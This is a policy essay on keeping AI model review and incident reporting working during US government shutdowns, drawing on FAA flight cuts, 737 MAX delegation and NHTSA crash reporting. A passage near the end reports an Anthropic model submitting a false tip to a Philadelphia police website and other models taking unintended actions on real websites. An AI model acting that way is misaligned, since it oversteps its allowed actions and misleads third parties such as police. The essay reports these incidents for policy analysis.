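Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the review would find half of such flaws, each day of delay costs $3 million, and the reviewer is away for 43 days, as in the 2025 shutdown. All of these numbers except the 43 days are illustrative. The delay costs $129 million, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw and the review finds it, so holding the model for review is worthwhile only if the flaw would cause a loss of more than $12.9 billion.

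That sum is large but plausible. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. On these assumptions, a 2% risk of a loss that size would not quite justify the hold, but even a one in 3,000 chance of a flaw that helped someone start a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage would.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way.

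| Assumption changed | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $12.9 billion |
| The closure lasts 3 days, not 43 | $0.9 billion |
| The review finds 10% of flaws, not 50% | $64.5 billion |
| Delay costs $30 million a day, not $3 million | $129 billion |
| The chance of a flaw is 0.2%, not 2% | $129 billion |

The same method shows when a limited release is the best choice. Suppose it avoids 80% of the loss that a review would prevent and costs half as much as a complete hold. With the original numbers, a limited release is better than a full release if the possible loss is above about $8 billion, and better than a complete hold if it is below about $32 billion. A law that allows only a full release or a complete hold would therefore get the cases between those figures wrong, including some of the likelier cyberattacks.

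### Where the calculation is weak

Nobody knows p or L for a new frontier model. Regulators can estimate how often new drugs turn out to be harmful because they have approved thousands of them. Frontier models have a record of only a few years, and each new model can do things its predecessors could not. Estimates of L for a catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to reverse the answer. If L includes human extinction, almost any p justifies holding every model forever, and the formula stops being useful. The developer knows most about the model and the cost of delay, but it has a reason to report a low p and a high c.

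An agency with fewer testers finds fewer flaws, which lowers q. The formula therefore favours release when staff cuts have weakened the review, and an administration could make a hold look pointless by dismissing testers. To prevent this, a law should set q at the level that a fully staffed review would achieve, and treat the missing staff as a failure to be corrected.

Officials also have to decide without knowing d. Nobody knew on 1 October 2025 that the shutdown would last 43 days. Many lapses end within days, so a hold on the first morning would have looked likely to cause little loss. By day 30, the decision should depend on how much longer the closure is likely to last and what a review would still prevent, not on losses from the days already spent. The calculation therefore does not set a maximum length for the hold, and any cap needs a separate justification.

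L is also smaller if the reviewer can examine the model after reopening and have the developer withdraw it, because the hold then prevents only the harm that would occur during the closure. This favours releasing a model that runs on the developer's own servers and whose worst effects would build up slowly, but not one whose weights anyone can download or one that could do irreversible harm within days.

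The harm from delay is also uncertain. Lost revenue overstates it when customers can use an older model and understates it when the new model would protect people. Anthropic's Mythos was useful to people defending computer networks but dangerous in the hands of attackers, so holding back such a model could also lead to deaths or financial losses. Holding back a model prevents little harm if equally capable ones are already available, as Anthropic argued in June. Only the extra risk that the new model adds should count against releasing it.

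The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The developer and its customers bear the losses from a delay, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model. A society could therefore reasonably require holds even when the possible loss is well below the break-even loss. The formula is most useful for exposing disagreements, because two people who disagree about a hold can see whether they differ about the danger, the quality of the review or the losses from waiting.

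### A hold as a political weapon

The most serious argument against holding models until their reviewer answers is that a budget dispute could then block new AI releases. An AI reviewer inside the Department of Homeland Security would have had no annual funding for 120 days of fiscal 2026, a third of the year. Under a strict hold, no covered model could have been released during that time, although Congress had never voted for a moratorium. A group of senators who wanted a moratorium could get one by blocking a spending bill. American developers would have to wait while foreign rivals kept releasing models, and RANE warns that even the limits of June 2026 could give Chinese companies an advantage.

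A hold also gives power to whoever runs the reviewing office. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions from it, and that these might begin as safety measures and end as controls on speech. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, has the same fear. It imagines an administration that delays one company's model while approving a competitor's, or gives one political party early access before an election. An office that can stop a release by not answering can do so without giving a reason that a court could examine.

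The argument is strong, but a hostile government can exploit its own inaction under any default rule. If silence counts as permission, an administration that dislikes regulation can abolish a review by emptying the office that conducts it. The safer design gives the least advantage to those who cause the inaction, and three measures would help.

The simplest option is to hold only the most capable models. Most new models add little to what people can already do, so a law could allow their release at the deadline even if the reviewer had not answered. Lawmakers have so far drawn the line by the amount of computing used in training, at 10²⁶ operations in several American proposals and 10²⁵ in the EU. De Mooy calls these thresholds a screen rather than a definition of risk, because developers can make a model much more capable after training without crossing them. A more precise proposal by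 annawang would cover a model only if it passed an absolute minimum and was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company that was merely catching up with a rival would not have to wait.

A cap on the pause would limit the damage from a long closure. For example, a held model could move to a limited release after 30 or 60 days without an answer. However, an official who wanted the model released would only have to wait, and a permanent staff shortage would eventually turn the rule into automatic approval. Allowing only a limited release at the cap reduces these risks, because a full release would still need someone's decision.

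Another body can review the model when the agency is absent. If the law names this substitute in advance and transfers the review to it after a set number of days, a budget dispute or vacant office can't block a release for long or let an unexamined model through. This addresses the concern about political abuse better than a cap does, because no single office keeps a veto. It works only if the substitute has enough staff, access to the model and the legal power to decide.

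Lawmakers who want to let the government stop models could add safeguards. The Center for American Progress recommends making the power temporary, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise supports a power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warns against making it too broad. Courts generally stay open for some time during a shutdown, so a company whose model was on hold could still seek judicial review. But a judge can review a hold more easily if the law states how long it may last and who must decide next.

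## Slowing the activity or delegating the checks: aviation

A new drug or AI model can be held until a reviewer is available, but thousands of flights are already under way when air traffic controllers stop coming to work. In November 2025 the FAA responded to a shortage of controllers by ordering airlines to cut flights. It had also sent home many of its safety inspectors, but no airline had to cut flights for that reason. Under an arrangement called delegation, a company's own employees can carry out some of the inspectors' official checks on the FAA's behalf.

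### The order to cut flights

Air traffic controllers are excepted staff, so they worked through the 2025 shutdown without pay. Many already worked ten-hour shifts six days a week because the FAA was short of controllers, according to Funk's *Trump held Americans’ Thanksgiving travel hostage to force through health care cuts* (2025). As the weeks passed, more of them missed work, citing stress or the need to earn money elsewhere.

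The FAA counts a "staffing trigger" each time it reduces traffic because a control facility has too few controllers. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that one New York radar facility had 170 triggers between August 2021 and August 2022. When the shutdown began, the FAA therefore already had a measure of its own capacity and some idea of what a normal month looked like.

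The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) took effect on 7 November. The agency's main reasons were concerns that pilots and others had raised in voluntary safety reports filed in October, and safety data showing growing stress at 40 busy airports. Unpredictable staff shortages were tiring the controllers who came to work. In a press release the day before the order took effect, the FAA (2025) also cited 2,740 delays over the previous weekend.

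The FAA first required airlines to cancel 4% of their domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at each of the 40 airports. It planned to raise the share to 10% within a week but stopped at 6%.

| Date in November 2025 | Planned cut | Cut required | Staffing triggers nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 4% | |
| 8 | 4% | 4% | 81, a record |
| 11 | 6% | 6% | 11 |
| 12 (shutdown ends) | 6% | 6% | 4 |
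| 14 | 10% | 6% | |
| 15 | 10% | 3% | |
| 17 | 10% | None | |

The Department of Transportation (2025) announced the freeze at 6% on 12 November, on the advice of the FAA's safety team, because controllers were coming back to work. The FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), which replaced the first order, let the agency change the percentage with a notice on its website, so it could adjust the cut more quickly as staffing changed.

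Airlines chose which flights to cancel. To protect small regional routes, the FAA capped cuts at 15% of any single operator's flights. It also promised that airlines would keep their slots (rights to take off or land at a crowded airport at a given time), which they can lose by not using them. An airline that flew more than the limit risked a fine of up to $75,000 per flight. From 10 November, companies could launch commercial rockets only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when fewer planes are flying. Short-staffed control facilities could also turn away optional traffic such as parachute flights and practice landings.

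Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights between 7 and 16 November, according to *FAA launches investigation into US airlines over flight cuts* (Yamat, 2025). Delta alone put its losses from the shutdown at $200 million. But airlines stopped complying with the FAA's order to cut flights as soon as they expected it to end. On 14 November they cancelled only 2% of US departures, when the FAA required 6% at the listed airports. On the last full day the requirement was 3%, but they cancelled only 0.25% of flights at those airports, fewer than on a normal day. The FAA investigated and closed the case in May 2026 with one warning and no fines, having found every other airline in "substantial compliance", according to the Miami Herald's *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts*.

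### Whether the evidence justified the cuts

Neither the FAA nor the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, published the safety data behind the order. Duffy said there had been more planes flying too close together and more runway incursions, in which a plane or vehicle is wrongly on a runway. On 5 November some airline executives asked the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, whether the agency was seeing risks they didn't know about. He answered that the decision was the FAA's, not theirs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts* (2025). House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) asked for the thresholds, the reasons for choosing 10% and the staffing figures for each airport.

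Some critics suspected that the administration wanted to make the shutdown painful enough to force Democrats to end it, and Senator Tammy Duckworth suggested this at a hearing. The trade publication The Air Current interviewed nine senior executives at six airlines, and all saw some political interference, according to One Mile at a Time's *FAA Won’t Share Data Justifying Flight Cuts, Airline Executives Skeptical*. The executives had a financial interest in that view. Duffy denied any political motive, and the White House accused Duckworth of playing politics.

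The safety case for the cuts had some support from outside the administration. The House Democrats acknowledged that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents, had said this kind of action was needed. According to AVweb's *Senators Probe Shutdown’s Strain On Aviation*, Chris Sununu, who leads the airlines' trade group, testified that airlines and the FAA had tracked several close calls on taxiways in the weeks before the order. His members lost money from the cuts, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

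The timing does not show whether the flight cuts were a safety measure or a pressure tactic, since either would have ended with the shutdown. The FAA could have gone on to 10% and chose not to, but by then Congress was about to reopen the government and further pressure would have had no purpose. The fall in triggers from 81 to 4 probably came mostly from controllers returning once the Senate had voted to restore their pay. Fewer flights do reduce triggers, because a trigger depends on the gap between traffic and staff, but a cut of 4% to 6% is too small to explain a fall that large.

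The 10% figure is the weakest part of the FAA's case, because nobody outside the agency could see how it followed from the triggers. Sununu also said that the shortages moved from place to place each day, while the list of 40 airports stayed fixed. If an agency published in advance how large a cut a given number of triggers would lead to, it would be harder to accuse of inventing the number.

### Work that passengers do not see

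Airlines estimated that delays and cancellations affected more than 6 million travellers in the autumn of 2025. Such disruption creates strong pressure to fix a shortage of controllers. On 25 January 2019, controller absences briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day.

Aviation safety inspectors check how airlines maintain their planes and train their pilots, approve repairs, and examine new aircraft before airlines may use them. Their absence doesn't cause queues at airports. When the 2018–19 shutdown began, the FAA sent home about 3,000 inspectors and engineers. Under its shutdown plan, the agency classed only 216 jobs in its aviation safety office as necessary to protect life, according to AVweb's *FAA Recalling Furloughed Safety Personnel*. After three weeks, the FAA raised that number to 3,113 and recalled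 more than 2,000 people to work without pay.

The agency expanded its list of excepted work to include medical certificates for pilots, some inspections and aircraft certificates, space launch licences, and waivers for commercial drones. In a statement explaining the recall, the FAA (2019) said that the longer a lapse lasts, "the more—not the fewer" safety staff it needs. Until 2009, it had treated all its inspectors as excepted and furloughed only a few. In 2013 it furloughed many, and later recalled a large number. A 2024 internal memo obtained by The American Prospect tells inspectors' managers to begin any shutdown "as if it were a long weekend".

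That is a reasonable way to start if the shutdown is short, as most are. An airline does not become unsafe because nobody inspects it for three days. But the danger grows as small problems accumulate, so a list of excepted staff drawn up on the first morning will be wrong by the fourth week. The FAA therefore reviewed the list throughout the shutdown and called people back in stages.

The FAA's legal argument for the recall could also help an AI regulator. It relied on a 1995 Justice Department opinion, which assumed that private business continues during a lapse. Under that assumption, planes keep flying, so the government must keep controllers at work to prevent deaths. The FAA extended this reasoning to newer activities, such as commercial drones and space launches. An AI testing office could argue that developers will keep releasing models during a lapse, so somebody must check them.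 It would still have to persuade its lawyers that the risk was imminent, which is harder for an untested model than for aircraft in flight.

In 2025 the FAA again listed field inspections among the work that would continue. But according to the Professional Aviation Safety Specialists (PASS), a union, the agency initially furloughed about 2,400 of the 3,800 employees PASS represents in its inspection division. About 60% of the union's wider membership, which includes the technicians who maintain navigation equipment, stayed at work (AIN 2025). Managers recalled inspectors on and off, and the inspectors did not know from week to week when they would work, according to PASS's *The Cost of a Government Shutdown*. A published plan can therefore accurately list an activity as continuing when only a fraction of the usual staff are doing it.

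Business aviation companies waited more than a month for some approvals, according to written testimony to the Senate from their trade association, NBAA (2025). Some aircraft stayed on the ground because nobody could complete the required checks. Inspectors did not review new flight simulators or approve changes to operating manuals, which held up new procedures meant to improve safety. The head of the manufacturers' association testified that the FAA could not accept any application to approve a new design. Airlines that were already flying got fewer routine visits because many inspectors were at home. One inspector told The American Prospect that he came back to 90 days of backlogged work.

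Aviation law requires companies to get approval before using a new aircraft or procedure, so these were delayed. The law has no rule for what an airline must do when nobody inspects it, so existing operations continued with less scrutiny. The FAA kept its emergency powers and grounded the MD-11 four days after a UPS cargo plane of that type crashed in Louisville on 4 November. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the NTSB also kept investigating accidents with help from FAA engineers, whereas it had largely stopped investigating during the 2018–19 shutdown.

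The Department of Transportation judged the same risk differently for rail. In its January 2026 shutdown plan, it kept railway inspectors at work, reasoning that railways are less likely to obey safety rules when inspectors are not visible. The department gave no figures, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to airlines.

The shortage of inspectors also outlasts shutdowns. Behm reported that a third of the inspector posts were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. Short-staffed offices sometimes use video for inspections that should be done in person, and the FAA's risk models, which help it decide where to inspect next, don't account for what a camera might miss. Unlike a shortage of controllers, a shortage of inspectors doesn't force United to cut its schedule.

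### The 737 MAX software fix

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated a flight control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing began to rewrite the software but had not finished when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason in March 2019, killing 157 people. The second crash happened about six weeks after the 35-day shutdown ended.

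The Wall Street Journal, citing US officials, reported that work on the MCAS software fix stopped for five weeks during the shutdown. The FAA denied that the shutdown caused any delay. According to The Week's *How the government shutdown reportedly stopped Boeing from fixing its 737 MAX*, the Journal also described prolonged technical disagreements between Boeing and the FAA, which would have slowed the fix in any case. The FAA recalled engineers in mid-January, which may have shortened the interruption if they included those working on MCAS.

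Even if the Journal was right, the shutdown may not have caused those 157 deaths. The day after the second crash, the FAA said it expected to require the new software by April. A requirement five weeks earlier would have come in late February or March, close to the date of the crash, and airlines would then have needed time to install the software. Regulators later found further problems and did not let the plane carry passengers again until late 2020.

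According to the Journal, nobody pushed to continue the work because experts at both Boeing and the FAA had concluded that there was no imminent threat to safety. Whether such a threat exists is also roughly the test for keeping staff at work in a shutdown. Yet in December 2018 an internal FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency believed warning pilots would be enough for the time being. A test based on imminent danger depends on how well the regulator understands the danger, and regulators understand new technologies least.

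### Companies that certify for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers and airlines to make official findings on its behalf. These employees, known as designees, remain on the company's payroll but must apply the FAA's rules. A large manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of them.

Delegation kept some work going when FAA staff were absent. During the 2018–19 shutdown, Airbus reported no significant slowdown in deliveries, and Delta used its own employees to approve pilots switching to a different type of plane, according to Fortune's *Government Shutdown Has ‘Inflicted Real Damage’ to U.S. Aviation System* (2019). But an FAA inspector still had to approve each new jet before an airline could add it to its fleet, so a plane that a designee had cleared could still sit unused.

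Official inquiries into the 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail even when the regulator is fully open. An international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some designees. An FAA office of roughly 45 people was overseeing about 1,500 of them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without sending the FAA documents that described the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

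The Democratic majority of the House transportation committee reached the harshest verdict, in September 2020. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Four designees knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the designees who replied perceived potential undue pressure. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was milder, judging the delegation system sound and recommending improvements.

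These findings are compatible, because designees did much ordinary work well but the system failed on a new feature whose danger the company had underestimated and whose details it had not fully disclosed. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual designees, made it illegal for companies to interfere with them, and restricted the FAA from delegating checks on new safety-critical features until it had examined the assumptions behind them.

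Delegation is therefore safest for routine checks with a clear standard, such as whether a pilot can land a given plane in a crosswind. The designee needs protection from the employer and a duty to report problems directly to the regulator. The regulator must be told when the design changes and needs enough people to recheck a sample of the work, but a shutdown removes those people. If the FAA's office of 45 had shrunk to 10, Boeing's 1,500 designees could have signed just as many approvals, and the FAA would have had little idea which approvals to doubt.

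For the same reason, an agency should not hand over a check for the first time on the day it closes. Boeing regained part of its authority to clear new 737 MAX and 787 jets for delivery on 29 September 2025, two days before the shutdown, after years in which the FAA did all those checks itself. Boeing's designees and FAA inspectors were to alternate weeks so the agency could compare results. This is a sensible way to restore trust gradually, but it depends on inspectors being at work in their assigned weeks.

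AI developers already test their own models, and their safety staff are a little like designees but lack the legal status. No American law gives them a duty to the government that overrides their employer's wishes, and CAISI has no power to approve them. Testing whether a model refuses certain harmful requests could suit delegation, since the government could rerun a sample of the tests later. Deciding that a new kind of ability is harmless is more like judging the safety of MCAS, and the government should keep that decision.

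### Tying AI limits to reviewer capacity

A law could slow the release or use of AI models when reviewers are scarce, as the FAA slowed flights. The law would need a measure of capacity that officials can calculate every week, and limits that tighten as the measure falls.

Suppose a full review of a frontier model takes 60 tester-days, and an office has 12 testers who each work 20 days a month. The office has 240 tester-days a month, enough for four reviews. If three testers resign, it can finish only three. When developers submit four models, the office reviews the three that seem most dangerous, and the fourth goes to a limited group of users until a tester is free. In a shutdown, the office can't finish any reviews, and every covered model starts with a limited release. These numbers are invented, but after a year of work an office could replace them with figures from its own records.

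The limits could apply to scale or permissions as well as release. A developer might have to cap the number of users, or require a person to confirm before the model spends money or changes files on someone else's computer. During a shortage of reviewers, developers could be barred from granting new permissions to models already in use, but the old permissions would remain. The FAA similarly turned away parachute flights while most airliners kept flying.

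Three features of the flight order are worth copying. The FAA applied the same percentage to every airline, so none gained an advantage by being exempt. It protected airlines' slots, so those that complied did not lose them. It also raised and lowered the limit in steps, which is less disruptive than closing the airspace. An AI law should set the steps in advance, which the FAA did not do. It should also treat a missing capacity report as zero capacity, because a closed office will not publish a figure. Developers would then know that the limits had tightened without an announcement.

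### Where the parallel fails

The FAA controls the airspace, and an airliner cannot depart from a major airport without a controller's clearance. When controllers are missing, traffic slows whether or not anyone issues an order. An AI developer needs nothing from CAISI to run a model on its own computers, so a limit on AI would depend entirely on the developer complying and on someone checking. Airlines ignored much of the order in its last days, even though the FAA had daily lists of their cancellations and could fine them for every extra flight.

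Capacity is also harder to measure in AI oversight than in aviation. The FAA knows each day which facilities are short of controllers, and each controller must qualify for the positions they work. Nobody has set an equivalent standard for AI testers. A headcount could also mislead. If a team of 12 loses its only specialist in biological weapons, it still has 92% of its staff but can no longer do one of its most important tests.

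Cutting flights by 10% reduces controllers' workload by roughly the same proportion. Capping a model's users barely reduces the testers' work, because a model with a thousand users takes about as long to examine as one with a hundred million. Only a limit on the number of new models reduces the office's backlog. A cap on users does reduce the harm that might occur before testing is finished, though not in proportion.

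The flight cuts also lasted ten days. Airlines could accept them because the controllers' pay was about to resume. If an AI office lost a third of its testers to resignations, the limits might last for years, and companies would lobby hard to remove them. Officials would also be tempted to lower the number of tester-days that counts as a full review.

The FAA sometimes limits companies for longer periods. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped Boeing's production of the model at 38 planes a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, during the shutdown. But it based the cap on the quality of Boeing's work, not on how many inspectors the FAA had. AI testers are more like those inspectors than like air traffic controllers, because nothing stops when they are missing. A law that tied AI releases to the number of testers would go further than the FAA has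 with United, whose planes keep flying while a third of the posts for its FAA inspectors are empty.

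## Keeping AI incident reporting working with few readers

Incident reports are supposed to catch problems that pre-release reviews miss, so they matter most when an office has too few testers. They need different protection than reviews do, because no developer has to wait for a response to a report. A report is useful only if somebody reads it, judges how serious it is and acts on it.

Six steps lie between an AI system causing harm and an authority limiting the damage.

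| Step | Who does it | If the authority has no staff |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | Developer, user or victim | Continues |
| Report it | Developer | Continues, because the legal duty remains |
| Receive the report | The authority's website or inbox | Continues if someone has kept the system running |
| Sort urgent reports from routine ones | The authority's staff | Stops |
| Act on the report | The authority's staff | Stops |
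| Warn others | The authority's staff | Stops |

If no one at the regulator reads a developer's incident report, the developer can fully obey the law without the report protecting anyone. Losing the warnings that regulators would otherwise send to other developers may do the most harm, because a method of getting around one model's safeguards often works on others, and a company may have little reason to tell its rivals about it.

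A shutdown can stop an agency from even receiving reports. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, closed its tiplines for fraud and identity theft, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How The US Government Shutdown Impacts Tech Oversight*. The agency planned to keep about 400 people, a third of its staff. An online form does not need 400 people to run, and someone who finds it closed may not come back six weeks later, though the FTC could argue that accepting reports it cannot act on misleads victims who need help quickly. The SEC kept its tip line open and had a contractor run its filing system.

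### What the recipient has to do

The main AI reporting laws are precise about the developer's deadline. Most are vague about the authority's.

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office "shall review" developers' reports, according to the law's text in the legal database Counsel Stack, but it has no deadline for the review. The office "may" review reports from the public, so if short-staffed it could lawfully ignore all of them.

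From 1 January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary would leave out any report that nobody opened, so if staff read no reports that year, it could look as though there had been no incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, is stricter with developers. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. The state's new office must review these reports and consider passing them to the Attorney General. The office has no deadline for its review either, and its yearly summary, due from 2028, also covers only the incidents it has reviewed.

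Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell a national authority about any serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains the time limits and notes that the first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

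| Duty | Developer's deadline | Recipient's duty | If nobody opens the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Review it, with no deadline | Nothing happens, and the yearly summary omits it |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Review it, with no deadline | Nothing happens, and the yearly summary omits it |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Act within seven days; notify the Commission | The authority breaks the law, but the system may stay in use |
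| EU, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | No set deadline | Nothing happens automatically |

Article 73 also helps when the authority is short of staff, because the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault without waiting for an answer. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no such duty.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has little practical effect yet. It formally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Probably few companies, if any, will have to report under Article 73 before those dates. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the Act only if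 their design changes significantly afterwards.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a requirement to keep records for five years.

New York's rule on copies of incident reports is better than California's. A developer may be able to satisfy New York by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, but it must send the state each report at the same time as it sends it to the federal authority. California has a similar exemption but doesn't require the copy. Under the EU's July 2026 regulation, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority. If nobody at the AI Office opens the report, the national authority misses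 it too.

### Incidents that the developer notices late

A reporting deadline cannot start until somebody notices the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with others in which its models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune, the police had marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

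Government staffing did not contribute to that delay. The tip probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's *SB 53*, whose definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

Laws differ on when a developer's deadline for reporting an incident starts to run. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, while in New York it can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The US rule for crashes of automated cars goes further, starting the deadline when the company receives any information about a crash, even an unverified news story or customer complaint.

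Starting the count earlier discourages a company from spending weeks deciding whether an event qualifies, but it does not help when the company does not know that anything happened. To cover those cases, a law would have to require monitoring, for example by making developers check logs within a few days for any model that can act on outside websites. Monitoring costs money and exposes more of users' activity to the company's staff. But in the Philadelphia case, only Anthropic had the records of what its model did, so no public office could have checked them instead.

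### What crash reports have led to

The closest working model for AI incident reporting is a crash reporting order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. It applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) names 106 companies covered by the order and estimates that they will file 9,574 reports a year.

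NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives a company five days to report a serious crash if the vehicle's driving automation system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Weekends and federal holidays count towards the five days. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

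In its June 2025 revision of the order, NHTSA ended a one-day deadline for some crashes, stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions and let companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly. It also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. These changes cut the industry's estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

Dropping minor collisions from crash reporting was sensible for NHTSA, which had fewer people to read the reports. After reviewing thousands of them, the agency had concluded that "fender bender" cases were less likely to lead to useful action. Dropping the empty monthly report is harder to defend, because an empty form takes almost no time to read and a missing one is a warning that a company's reporting may have broken down. Without that form, the agency may not be able to tell whether a company had no crashes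 or has stopped looking for them.

In August 2025 NHTSA disclosed that it was looking into crash reports that Tesla had submitted "several months or more" after the crashes, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An empty-form rule might not have exposed the fault if Tesla was filing other reports at the time. Detecting the delays required comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report, which software could do every night. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the revised order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting.

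Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 by January 2026. The agency still opened or upgraded more than 30 investigations from January 2025 onwards, according to Mondaq's *Driving Into 2026*. It also sent Tesla a letter about the late reports on 10 October 2025, ten days into the shutdown, so at least some of its investigators were at work.

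The number of new investigations is weak evidence that the smaller agency is coping. Opening a case takes far less work than finishing one, and the count covers all kinds of vehicle defects, not just those in automated driving. NHTSA says the crash reports have informed "numerous" investigations into driver-assistance systems, but it made that claim while asking for permission to keep collecting the reports.

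Some dangers never reach the agency as crash reports. In November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked after robotaxis reportedly continued to pass stopped school buses illegally, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't cover a robotaxi that passes a bus without hitting anything. Commenters asked NHTSA to count near misses, but it declined because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA depends on complaints and news reports to learn of such cases, and these also require people to read them.

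Reading the reports takes much less labour than acting on them. If a trained reader needed 15 minutes for each one, a year's reports would take about 2,400 hours, a little more than one full-time job. A 43-day closure would leave roughly 1,130 unread, which would take one person seven weeks to clear if no new reports arrived. Under definitions as narrow as California's, AI incident offices will probably receive few reports, but each one might occupy a specialist for days, so losing that specialist would do more damage than losing several clerks.

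### Reporting rules that expire

Reporting can also weaken when the approval or order behind it expires. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal agency's request for information unless the White House budget office has approved it. The office renewed its approval of the crash order for three years on 6 March 2023. NHTSA published its first notice about the next renewal on 4 March 2026, two days before the approval was due to expire, and in late May it was still applying for a "reinstatement". A company could perhaps have argued that it owed no reports that spring. The order itself expires in April 2028, although NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

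The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, hours before the shutdown began. It protected companies from certain lawsuits when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks with the government and one another. Sharing was voluntary, so this protection was one of the main reasons company lawyers agreed to it. In November, Congress revived the law in the act that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026.

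For six weeks, companies that sent warnings took a greater legal risk. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, also had fewer people to read the warnings, because it had expected to keep about a third of its staff in a funding lapse. It is hard to measure how much sharing fell, because companies also exchange warnings through private groups. An AI law that relies on voluntary reports should not let its legal protections expire on the last day of the fiscal year, when government funding may also run out.

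### Receipt, copies and escalation

The cheapest safeguard is a system that accepts reports at any hour, records the time and sends the developer a receipt. The time stamp settles disputes about whether the developer met its deadline and shows how long the report waited. An authority can pay a contractor in advance to host the system and keep it secure.

The drawback is that a developer with an official receipt may wrongly assume that the government is dealing with the problem. The receipt should therefore state whether a person has read the report, and the law should make the developer responsible for containing the incident in the meantime.

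If the first authority closes, a second can still read its own copy of a report, as long as the two do not depend on the same budget. The developer should send both copies, as in New York, so that the second does not depend on staff at the first to forward it. Existing regulators may also be able to use the reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that authorities could address many of the risks that such reports uncover without new powers specific to AI.

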